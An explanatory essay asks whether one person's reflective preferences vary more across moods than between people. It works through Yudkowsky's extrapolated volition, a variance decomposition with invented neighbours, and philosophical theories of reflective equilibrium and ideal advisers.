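# How much one person's reflective preferences vary across moods and circumstances

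## What the question asks and where it comes from

People disagree with one another about what matters, and most people's own views also change from one occasion to the next. It is an open question whether views vary more between people or within one person. The question is harder to answer for the views people reach after careful thought than for whatever they happen to say when asked.

In an invented example, Joan, a schoolteacher, thinks hard on three occasions about what share of her income she ought to give to save the lives of strangers abroad. In a good week in June, she settles on 10%. In November, two weeks after burying her brother, she feels that money is trivial beside a life and says 25%. In February, after her school announces layoffs, she lies awake over the mortgage and says 1%. Her neighbour Martin does the same in similar weeks of his own life and says 8%, 12% and 4%. Their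 averages are four points apart, but Joan's own answers range over 24 points. Her answer when frightened is closer to Martin's answer when frightened than to the one she gave in June.

If Joan had instead said 11, 12 and 13, and Martin 2, 3 and 4, anyone would say that the two neighbours have different values and that their moods hardly matter. So the comparison has to be based on people's actual answers, and the result may well differ between questions.

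### What varies, and for how long

"What Joan wants" can mean three things. Her momentary preference is what she says or chooses at the time, such as the figure she writes down in February. Her stated values are the general commitments she would endorse, such as that comfortable people should help those in mortal need. She can hold that value through all three months while the figure varies, because it leaves open how much help she owes. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed, careful thought.

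Joan cannot discover her reflective preference just by looking inward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose 2004 proposal gave the question much of its present form, made this point in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) using the example of Bob, who believes abortion is wrong. In Yudkowsky's account, Bob's morality has to unfold from a compact starting point, and Bob can be mistaken about where it leads. He may have the facts about fetuses wrong, or he may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his religious upbringing as a guide but still, without noticing, let it affect how he weighs his reasons. This last kind of error is the most relevant here, since a bad night's sleep could affect his weighing in much the same way. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to differ on how far to trust Bob's own account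 of his morals.

Moods, circumstances and lasting changes in a person are also separate sources of variation. A mood, such as contentment, irritability or dread, is a feeling that lasts for hours, sometimes days, and affects a person's response to many things at once. A circumstance is the situation a person is in, such as hunger, poverty, danger or the company of friends. Lasting change happens over years, and it is why someone may answer differently at fifty than at thirty. Real episodes mix all three. Joan's bereavement is a circumstance, it brings on a low mood that comes and goes, and it may change her permanently.

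The time scale matters because moods lift and many circumstances pass. If Joan is back at 10% by the next summer, it is hard to describe her February answer as something she learned. If at sixty she gives a quarter of her income every year and can explain why, most people would call that growth and take the later answer as the better guide to what she wants. Surveys taken years apart therefore measure something different from surveys taken hours apart, even when the question is the same.

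### Extrapolated volition

Philosophers have long tried to define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want or advise. The AI version of this idea starts from a practical worry about an assistant powerful enough to carry out a request exactly as stated. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would honour his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

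Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more as he wishes to be. Knowing more would lead Fred to choose the right box. Thinking longer would help when he has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. For example, he plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it. Being more as he wishes to be would reduce the influence of feelings he disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self, and Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

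*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online reference page about the proposal on Arbital, restates these conditions for a single person as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. To illustrate self-knowledge, it describes a campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of kindness, but who would drop the cause after seeing a printout showing the bitterness behind it. The page acknowledges that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

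That concession matters for Joan's case. Fred disowns his hatred, so it is clear which way to correct his preferences. Joan, however, might well say in November that grief let her see properly for once, and in June that it had knocked her off balance. Correcting for feelings she would reject therefore requires first deciding whether to rely on her judgment in November or in June.

Yudkowsky proposed three quantities, which he called ad hoc, for describing how extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer:

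- *Spread* is unpredictability in the extrapolated volition. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Given a banana, the person would not want it; denied one, the same person would complain indignantly.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. At short distance the person readily agrees once someone explains. At medium distance agreement takes long education and argument. At long distance the present self finds the result incomprehensible.

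He defined all three for an individual, and a change of mood can produce two of them without any disagreement between people. Joan's extrapolated volition has spread if her reflection would end at 25% when it starts in grief and at 5% when it starts in fear. It has muddle if the contented Joan would regret having given a quarter of her income and the grieving Joan would be ashamed of having given less, because she will then object to whatever anyone does on her behalf. Distance is less relevant because it concerns how far an answer lies from the present self, and Joan could understand each of her three figures in any of the three months.

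### How the person came to be the unit, and who objected

The full proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is that an AI should act on the extrapolated volition of humankind where it coheres. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, each belonging to one person. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%, so coherence is not a simple majority vote.

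This scheme allowed for variation within a person from the start. Volitions count towards coherence on a matter only if they are unspread and unmuddled on that matter, and muddled opposition carries less weight. If spread and muddle grow too great, the young AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky recognised the problem, writing that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection". The paper does not estimate how heavily an ordinary person's volitions would be discounted, or how much would remain afterwards.

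Yudkowsky's blog post *The Meaning of Right* (2008) equates what is right with, roughly, what a person's own morality would lead them to conclude after hearing all the arguments. In the comments, a reader named Marcello doubted that such an extrapolation would cohere "even if you only consider one person". Marcello argued that evolution left human values as a jumble rather than a consistent system, so the order in which someone hears the arguments, and their mood at the time, could decide which ones they come to trust. Even a cup of coffee might determine how some conflicts between parts of the brain are resolved. Marcello then asked what an AI should do if a person's reflection could lead to several different stable conclusions, or to none.

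Yudkowsky replied that one should build the AI to act only where coherence exists. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why anyone should expect coherence at all. He argued that few computations give the same output regardless of the order of their inputs, and that plenty of evidence shows the order of moral arguments affects human judgement. He added that even if most orderings led to the same conclusion, that conclusion might be an accident of how minds work, with no moral authority.

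In the comments on his post *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that people "don't start out all that tremendously coherent" and that one person might reach different end points by hearing things in different orders. He tentatively suggested running through all the orderings, overlaying the results and looking for what they share. This would apply to one person the same operation that CEV performs on a population.

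The question also arises from online debates about whose wishes an AI should extrapolate (everyone's, the developers', or a single person's). Participants often assumed that fewer people would mean less conflict, and some replied that one person is already a group. On that view, the natural unit is the person-moment, meaning one person at one time, in one mood and situation. This raises the question of whether one person's preferences at two moments can differ more than two neighbours' preferences do on an ordinary day. Neither Marcello's objection nor Wei Dai's includes the claim that they do. Both require only that mood or order can change the preferences a person ends up with, which could be true even if differences between people were ten times larger. The debate raises the possibility that preferences vary more across one person's moods than between people, but that conjecture needs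 its own evidence.

### Size, survival and consequence

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three matters that can come apart.

One is size, meaning how much a person's answers vary between occasions compared with how much people's usual answers differ from each other. Researchers can measure this for any question they can ask the same people twice. But they mostly measure stated answers, and the figure Joan gave on a form in February is at best a clue to her reflective preference.

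It is much harder to find out whether the variation survives reflection. The hopeful view is that moods are like Fred's false belief about the box, and that an informed and patient Joan would converge on one figure from any starting point. Yudkowsky is more cautious in his paper, writing that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can either reduce spread or amplify it. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia, but someone unsure what kind of person to become carries that doubt into hundreds of later decisions. He also supposes that Fred, educated for years until he could program an AI himself, would probably write different AIs in different branches of history. In an online discussion titled *CEV*, one contributor argued that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", because people's pictures of their ideal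 selves differ more than their everyday wants do. The contributor was comparing different people, but Joan may also have different ideals when grieving than when contented.

People are also in a mood when they reflect. De Cruz, in *In the Mood*, draws on the cognitive science of moods and emotions to argue that mood is more than incidental to philosophical texts, with examples from Nietzsche and Carnap. If that holds for professional philosophers, then telling Joan to think more carefully will not by itself remove mood's influence on her answer.

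It isn't obvious that people should always want to remove a mood's influence on their preferences. In a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky distinguished influences he would accept on his moral views, such as learning a new fact, from those he would not, such as someone giving him a drug. Grief involves both kinds of influence. It disturbs sleep and attention roughly as a drug might, but through it Joan also learns what a death does to the people left behind, which she understood only slightly in June.

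The size of the variation is only a limited guide to acting on many people's values, because it also matters which questions the variation affects. Arbital gives the example of people who firmly agree that they don't want a runaway AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. An AI acting on their values should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. Similarly, if Joan's moods change her preferences only on questions where nobody needs a common answer, even large changes could be harmless.

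The page also considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, but a helper could still sensibly offer all three at once and see what the person picks, or let the person choose and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, Arbital recommends falling back on one of the simpler options.

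For weightier questions, the same finding could support opposite conclusions. Suppose that Joan, as her moods change over a year, really does hold most of the positions her neighbours hold. This might mean that choosing her wishes over Martin's matters less than people fear, since each of them already holds many of the same positions at one time or another. Or it might mean that neither has a reflective preference definite enough for an AI to act on. Which conclusion is better depends on whether Joan's positions would converge if she thought for longer, and on whether all the remaining ones would be tolerable to live under.

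## How to compare variation within a person with variation between people

Joan's answers about how much to give ranged over 24 points, while her average differed from Martin's by only four. The first figure compares single answers, and the second compares averages, in which each neighbour's good and bad weeks have largely cancelled out. A fair test of whether Joan differs more from herself than from Martin has to use single answers for both comparisons.

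### The parts of an answer

Statisticians make such comparisons by writing each answer as a sum:

answer = overall mean + person effect + common mood effect + person-by-mood interaction + error

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, use the same five terms to judge how reliable a clinical measurement is. Their counterpart to the common mood effect is a "bias", such as a rater scoring every patient too high. They want to remove that bias, whereas the common mood effect is part of what one wants to find out here.

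Suppose a third neighbour, Ruth, answers the same question as Joan and Martin. The invented figures are percentages of income, and "mood" covers both the feeling and the circumstance that caused it.

| | Contented | Grieving | Frightened | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 10 | 25 | 1 | 12 |
| Martin | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Ruth | 15 | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Mood average | 11 | 19 | 6 | 12 |

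The overall mean is 12. A person effect is someone's average minus that mean, so it is 0 for Joan, −4 for Martin and +4 for Ruth. The common mood effect is the average for a mood minus the same mean, which gives −1 for contentment, +7 for grief and −6 for fear.

These effects alone would give Joan a figure of 12 + 0 + 7 = 19 when she is grieving. She actually says 25. The extra 6 points are her interaction with grief, because grief raises her figure more than it raises other people's. Martin's interaction with grief is −3, because he says 12 when the two effects alone would give 15.

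Error is whatever would change if Joan answered again in the same mood with the same views. She might misread "income" as income after tax, or pick 25 because it is a round number. With only one answer in each cell, we can't separate her error from her interaction. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) uses a similar table of three people's anxiety in three situations, and its interactions also contain any error. The arithmetic below assumes that the neighbours make no errors.

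The interaction between person and situation can explain more of the variance than either does alone. Lakey reports that across 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons, the interaction accounted for 17% of the variance, stable differences between people for 8%, and the situations themselves for 7%. These figures are for anxiety, and preferences may follow a different pattern.

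### Three pairs of answers

In a hypothetical large town, each neighbour represents a third of the people, and each mood takes up a third of everyone's time. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the size of each part. P is the variance of the person effects, M of the common mood effects, X of the interactions and E of the errors. In this town, P is 10.7, M is 28.7, X is 10.4 and E is zero.

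If two numbers come independently from the same pool, their squared difference is on average twice the pool's variance, because each number varies separately around the shared mean. To find the average squared difference between any two answers, one can therefore ignore the parts they share and double the variance of the rest.

| Pair | Parts that cancel | Expected squared difference | In the town |
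|---|---|---|---|
| One person at two random moments | Mean, person effect | 2(M + X + E) | 78.2 |
| Two people in the same mood | Mean, common mood effect | 2(P + X + E) | 42.2 |
| Two people, each in a random mood | Mean | 2(P + M + X + E) | 99.6 |

Square roots turn these back into percentage points of income: roughly 8.8, 6.5 and 10.0.

The expected squared difference between the answers of two random people in random moods is 2P larger than that between two answers from one person in random moods. P is a variance and cannot be negative, so on average one person cannot differ from themselves more than random people in random moods differ from each other. This result doesn't depend on the five-part sum. A person's answers at two random moments have an expected squared difference of twice that person's own variance, while for two random people it is twice the variance of all answers in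 the town. The variance of all answers equals the average of people's own variances plus the variance of people's averages, so the gap is twice the variance of people's averages, however moods affect people.

This rules out the boldest reading of the conjecture before anyone collects data, but only when moments are chosen at random. Suppose half the people in a town support a plan only when happy, the other half support it only when sad, and everyone is happy half the time. If a researcher compares each person's happy answer with their sad one, everyone contradicts themselves every time, while two random people disagree only half the time. The gap appears because the researcher picked contrasting moments. At two random moments, each person would also disagree with themselves half the time.

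### What can still be true

One person's answers in different moods can differ more than the answers of two people who share a mood. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first leaves 2(M − P), so this happens exactly when the variance of the common mood effect (M) is larger than the variance of the person effect (P). In the invented town, M is nearly three times P, so two mourners at the same funeral would usually agree more closely with each other than either would with their own answer from another week.

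The interaction drops out of that subtraction. Joan's unusual response to grief makes her differ from her contented self, but also from Martin when both are grieving. Evidence that people react differently to moods therefore doesn't support the claim that people in the same mood differ less from each other than one person differs across moods.

A weaker claim is that answers vary more within people than people's stable averages vary from each other. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

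intraclass correlation = P / (P + M + X + E)

It falls below one half exactly when M + X + E exceeds P. In the town it is 0.21. Real data on passing states often look like this. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* tracked how 54 people expressed traits such as extraversion from moment to moment, and found that the variance within people tended to exceed the variance between their averages.

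Dividing the first row of the table by the third gives one minus the intraclass correlation. When the correlation is one half, the expected squared difference within a person is half of that between random people, so Joan is still closer to herself than to a stranger, on average. The two differences are equal only when the correlation is zero. A low correlation doesn't establish that M exceeds P, because interaction and error may make up much of the total.

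Some studies report another version, which Liljequist and colleagues call consistency, as opposed to absolute agreement. It leaves M out of the denominator and so measures whether people keep their order and their distances from one another when everyone's answers shift together. For the town it is 0.51, so the same nine answers can give a value above or below one half, depending on whether a shift that affects everyone counts as variation.

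### Yes-or-no questions

Many moral questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the younger of two patients should get a kidney. Suppose person i says yes with probability pᵢ at a random moment. On two independent occasions, that person gives different answers (yes then no, or no then yes) with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If p̄ is the average of everyone's pᵢ, two random people disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄).

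The average rate at which people disagree with themselves is 2p̄ minus twice the average of pᵢ². The rate at which different people disagree with each other is 2p̄ minus twice p̄². Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves twice the difference between the average of pᵢ² and p̄², which is twice the variance of pᵢ and so cannot be negative.

Suppose half the population says yes 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. On average, one person's answers on two occasions differ 40% of the time, while the answers of two people chosen at random differ 48% of the time. The eight-point gap is twice the variance of pᵢ, the rate at which each person says yes, which is 0.04. If everyone said yes 60% of the time, both rates would be 48%. Nobody could then tell people apart by their long-run answers, even though any two of them would disagree almost half the time.

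### Why the same people can yield different results

Error affects all three formulas for pairs equally, so it cannot change which pair differs most, but it does lower the intraclass correlation. Over many occasions, a person's slips average out and barely change their stable average. Each slip still adds to the variation within that person, so careless answering can be mistaken for changeable values.

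One way to measure error is to repeat a question before anything can have changed. m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* describes such a test by the makers of that phone-survey platform. ESM and EMA are methods of questioning people repeatedly during daily life. For a week, 91 people received ten prompts a day and rated twelve emotions from 0 to 100, with one randomly chosen emotion appearing twice in the same survey. The two ratings, made seconds apart, differed by about 8 points. Half the average squared difference estimates the error variance, which came to about 27% of the variation within people. If people remembered and repeated their first rating, this figure underestimates the error.

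An error of that size can change a conclusion. If a study found an intraclass correlation of 0.45, and 27% of its within-person variance were error, removing the error would raise the correlation to 0.53. Researchers rarely make this correction. In *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies*, Vogelsmeier, Jongerling and Maassen (2024) surveyed 42 researchers who work with such repeated questionnaires. They had corrected scores for measurement error in only three of 51 cases.

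The choice of question matters as much. If the neighbours are asked how wrong it is, from 0 to 100, to let a child drown to keep one's shoes dry, all three will say about 98 every time. The intraclass correlation may then be close to zero, because the only variation left is a point or two of error. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that, in laboratory tasks, the correlation falls when people are more alike, even if the error stays the same. This can seriously mislead research on values, because a low correlation can be a sign of firm consensus. A person effect can mislead in the other direction, since on a vague scale Martin's lower scores may show only how he uses numbers. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how viewers rate artworks, considers two indices of private taste, one that counts such overall differences between raters and one that ignores them,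 and does not strongly favour either.

The choice of population has a similar effect. *Are we capturing individual differences?* notes that the reliability of social cognition tests is a property of the sample, not of the measure. Members of a single congregation will probably show a smaller P on questions about religion than a whole country would, and so a lower correlation, even if moods affect them no more than they affect other people.

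The result also depends on which moods the researcher samples. If the researcher never reaches the neighbours while they are grieving, the middle column of the invented table disappears. The intraclass correlation then rises from 0.21 to 0.64, and P now exceeds M, even though Joan, Martin and Ruth have not changed. A survey that reaches people only on ordinary weekdays will make them look steadier than they are over a lifetime, and an experiment built around extreme states will make them look less steady.

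Even an accurate average of within-person variance can describe very few people well. Joan's answers have a variance of 98, Martin's 10.7 and Ruth's 8.7. The expected squared difference between Joan's answers at two random moments is 196, about twice that between the answers of two random townspeople, although on average one person's answers cannot differ more than those of two random people. *Putting the individual into reliability* (Williams, Martin and Rast, 2021) reports a similar spread in within-person variance for the reaction times of 121 people, who each counted digits on a screen in about 90 trials. The least consistent person's variance was 11 times that of the most consistent. The overall intraclass correlation was 0.21, but when the researchers let within-person variance differ between people, the individual figures ranged from 0.08 to 0.51. Reaction times cannot show whether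 people differ as much in the steadiness of their values.

Part of such a spread can come from the scale. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, Anvari, Rensing and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who averages 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 has little room to go lower, so their answers cannot vary as much as those of someone near the middle. Martin, who averages 8% and cannot give less than 0%, faces the same limit. Anvari and colleagues also checked whether some people vary their ratings widely whatever the question. Among 399 people, variability in emotion or personality was associated with variability in rating unrelated images in only one of ten comparisons, which suggests that most unusually variable people do not just vary their ratings on everything.

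### The ideal study

Medical statisticians have worked out how to separate a person's own reaction from chance. Senn (2014), in *Mastering variation*, imagines a trial in which every patient with high blood pressure takes a drug and a placebo in random order. Some patients seem to respond and others don't, but a single run can't show whether the drug affects them differently or the apparent responders were just measured on a good day. Senn therefore has every patient repeat the whole trial. If the same patients respond the second time, they differ from the others in how the drug affects them. If the first result doesn't predict the second, the apparent differences in response were due to chance.

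Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, explain that researchers can separate the interaction between patient and treatment from other sources of variation only if they repeat each treatment within each patient. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* applies this idea by giving each patient four blood-pressure drugs and repeating two of them. Such trials are uncommon. *Response heterogeneity*, which discusses the problem in psychiatry and chronic pain, attributes this to their length, their cost, ethical obstacles and the chance that one treatment's effects will linger into the next period.

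An ideal study of moods rather than drugs would have the same people answer the same questions in several moods, at least twice in each, both before and after reflection. The estimates rely on covariance, which measures how much two sets of answers rise and fall together from person to person. Errors on separate occasions are unrelated, so on average they add nothing to the covariance, which then reflects only what the two sets of answers share.

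| Component | What researchers would estimate it from |
|---|---|
| Error (E) | Half the average squared difference between a person's two answers in the same mood |
| Person effect (P) | Covariance between people's answers in one mood and the same people's answers in another |
| Person-by-mood interaction (X) | Covariance between people's two answers in the same mood, minus P |
| Common mood effect (M) | Variance of the mood averages, after allowing for the limited number of people |
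| Effect of reflection | Change in all four, compared with people who answer again without reflecting |

When researchers ask someone the same question twice, the time between the answers affects what counts as error. Answers given a minute apart in one spell of grief differ only through careless mistakes. Answers from separate spells also differ because the spells themselves differ, and that difference may be a real change of view. The best design would include both kinds of repeat, so that researchers don't mistake a passing but sincere preference for carelessness.

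Less complete designs recover only some of the components. When researchers ask people the same question twice without recording their moods, they can estimate P but cannot separate M, X and E. An experiment that puts one group in a sad mood and another in a happy one can estimate the common mood effect but cannot show whose answers moved unusually far. A diary can reveal a common mood effect only if researchers sort the answers by mood instead of by prompt number, since one person may be cheerful at the fifth prompt of the week and another miserable. It is therefore unsurprising that time by itself contributed nothing to the variance in *Do you feel your body right now?*, where people rated their bodily sensations several times a day. Stable differences between people made up 24–33% of the variance, the interaction of person and time 24–29%, and the residual 29–37%.

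Comparing the variances before and after reflection bears most directly on reflective preferences. If moods merely distort what people want, M and X should shrink towards zero as people think, while P remains. If people reason to different conclusions in different moods, M or X should persist or grow. The intraclass correlation alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, because reflection may also bring people closer to one another. If it halved all four variances, the correlation would not change. Participants would also have to reflect in each mood, because if everyone waited until they felt calm, the study would show only what people prefer after calm reflection.

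## Philosophical arguments about whether a person has one reflective view

Many philosophers would see nothing wrong with letting people reflect only when they feel calm. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), recommended that people start moral reflection from the judgments they make when neither frightened nor upset. On that advice, Joan should set aside the answers she gave in grief and in fear and start from the 10% she chose in June. But calm is also a mood, so the advice may favor one mood over others rather than remove the influence of mood.

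### Starting from calm judgments

In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person collects judgments about right and wrong, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises one or the other when they clash. Suppose Joan judges that she would have to ruin an expensive coat to save a drowning child, and also that she may keep nine-tenths of her salary while strangers die abroad. The principle that people must prevent deaths whenever they can do so cheaply fits her judgment about the child but not the one about her salary. She can decide that she must give more, limit the principle to people nearby, or look for a different principle. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree.

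The method has two main versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls narrow and wide. In the narrow version, Joan only tidies up her starting judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories about people and society, and she may abandon any of her starting judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task but accepted that it might radically change a person's sense of justice.

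Rawls started only from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well enough informed, are not scared or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence.

The condition about fear and distress rules out Joan's answers from November and February. But whatever she gives comes out of her own pay, so the condition about standing to gain or lose rules out her June answer too. And if she hesitated over 10% but felt sure of 25%, the condition about confidence favours 25%, which the condition about distress rules out.

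The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joseph Raz's objection to the confidence condition. If the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, it seems self-defeating to leave out some of the judgments that capacity produces. Judgments held with little confidence will probably be dropped during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand. The encyclopedia's example is someone with far-right commitments who dimly feels the appeal of equality. The confidence condition would exclude the judgments that good principles might have supported.

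The same reasoning applies to mood. If Joan feels the claims of strangers strongly only when she is grieving, a rule that discards judgments made in grief excludes those claims before she has examined them. The philosopher David Lewis preferred to include every opinion. He thought that nobody had reached a real equilibrium if their theories conflicted with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

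Calling fear a distortion also assumes there is something for it to distort. David Enoch made a related point in 2005 with the example of a watch, which the online writer Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* quotes. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, if how much Joan owes to strangers doesn't depend on what she thinks, calm may well help her find the right amount. If the right amount for her is whatever she would conclude on reflection, we need a reason to count only her calm conclusions.

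A frightened or sleepless person makes more mistakes, so Joan will probably be better at working out what her gift would achieve, and whether she could still pay the mortgage, when she is calm. It is less clear that being calm makes her better at deciding how much a stranger's death matters compared with her own security.

Even a good filter on Joan's initial judgments would not determine her final view. In reflective equilibrium, a principle or an argument changes the outcome only if the person finds it convincing. If Joan's mood affects what she finds convincing, it can influence every later step. To prevent this, she would have to stay calm throughout a process that Rawls thought nobody could complete.

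### Advisers who know everything

Other philosophers have hoped that information would correct preferences that calm cannot, much as learning where the diamond was would have corrected Fred's request for box A. On ideal-adviser theories, what is good for someone depends on what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for them. Railton is a leading defender of this approach (*Moral Realism*, 1986). *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) restates his view as the claim that something is good for a person if their ideal version would want the actual person to desire it. The adviser and the person can want different things for themselves. The online writer crazy88 and a co-author, who compare these theories with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the session times,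 although an adviser who knew everything would not need to.

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a related test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* describes and criticises it. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant available information, presented as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. He ruled out the influence of prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. So while Rawls would ask Joan to wait until her fear had passed, Brandt would also object if she took a tranquilliser to make it pass.

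Brandt's test can leave a person with conflicting desires. He accepted that some desires learned early in life may resist all facts and logic, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving would then count as rational if it outlasted every vivid reminder of the harm. Joan's dread of poverty might come from childhood and survive any amount of information, and her wish to save strangers might survive too. Both desires would then be rational, and she could not use the test to decide how much to give.

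Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. The objection closest to Joan's case is the one that crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so there is a separate ideal adviser for each moment, and these advisers may disagree. Choosing one moment's adviser looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh one adviser's preferences against another's. The claim that they would all agree is substantial and needs a defence, since the theory doesn't guarantee that a fully informed version of the grieving Joan would give the same advice as a fully informed version of the frightened one.

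Sobel's other arguments make it less likely that the two versions would come to agree once they knew everything. He claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. For example, an adviser who has spent decades in comfort will not experience a life of sacrifice the way someone who had known nothing else would.

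To avoid this, the adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then judge every life from the viewpoint of someone who remembers them all, which may be very different from the viewpoint of someone living just one of them. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. She might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, because she has known perfection.

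Norlin's (1995) review explains a similar difficulty that Connie Rosati raised the same year. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. The difficulty is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality left on which to base a preference.

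Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt person hurts her friends. If the blunt person lacks empathy, the advice may move her no more than a chocolate-lover's order would move someone who hates chocolate.

A person can have all the relevant information and still lack a stable preference. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and prefer being married if they stay single. More facts would not help, because each choice changes the preferences by which the person would judge it, which is a case of what Yudkowsky called muddle.

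Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that a person can represent the same facts in different ways and that their desires may respond differently to each. A table of malaria deaths and a film about one sick child could convey much of the same information but leave Joan wanting different things. Miyazono discusses the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's principle that a desire has stronger effects when a person more vividly perceives or imagines the things they associate with it, which would explain the difference. Brandt's instruction to be as vivid as possible doesn't help much if Joan can picture both the dying child and the lost house in perfect detail, because she still has to picture one first.

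Defenders of ideal advisers have good replies to Rosati. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that imagining such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to advisers who know everything, so a theory could instead ask what Joan would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person knows the available information and is free of emotional distress. An adviser in these conditions is easier to imagine, but requiring freedom from distress brings back Rawls's preference for calm.

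In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu considers the worry that people would not care about advice from their fully informed selves. Beaulieu's answer counts people's personal ideals as part of what already motivates them. If Joan wishes she were more generous, she has a reason to listen to a more generous version of herself.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since no moral theory could meet that standard. An adviser who may err can work with incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself. The discussion also covers Anton Tupa's suggestion that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it, without taking on the outlook of the person living it. One commenter proposes that if informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we should accept that neither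 is better for that person.

crazy88 and the co-author favour a parliament in which versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and bargain. They offer it as a way of finding out roughly what someone values, not as a definition of what is good for that person, so it can be useful without being perfect.

These replies keep the ideal adviser as a source of guidance, but most do so by accepting that a person's informed selves may disagree. Joan could still use her advisers' recommendations if they ranged from 9% to 11%, but she would learn very little from them if they ranged from 1% to 25%.

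### Choosing how to improve a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what makes one version of a person an improvement on another. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if they would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the facts or removing their biases. If a robot's goal is written into its program, an engineer could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, which idealization is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. So nobody can check whether the process preserved a person's true values, because on this view those values are whatever the process produces.

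Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. Before she reads it, doing so looks to her like brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. Deciding whether her ideal self has read the book requires deciding which description is right.

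Carlsmith argues that requiring full information doesn't tell people how to resolve the conflicts that remain once they know everything. It also doesn't specify the order in which they learn things, the difficulty that Marcello and Wei Dai raised. Philosophers often add that the ideal self should be imaginative, empathetic or dispassionate. Those additions are value judgments, and Carlsmith asks why people should trust their judgment more when they are calm than when they are emotional.

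Letting each person choose the process instead may not produce a single view, because people are often as torn about how to reflect as about what to do. Carlsmith suggests that their choice might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Joan's choice of process might likewise differ between June and November.

Asking which process of reflection a person's ideal self would choose is circular, because one must already know which self is ideal. It also isn't enough for the self that a process creates to approve of it, because successful brainwashing could pass that test.

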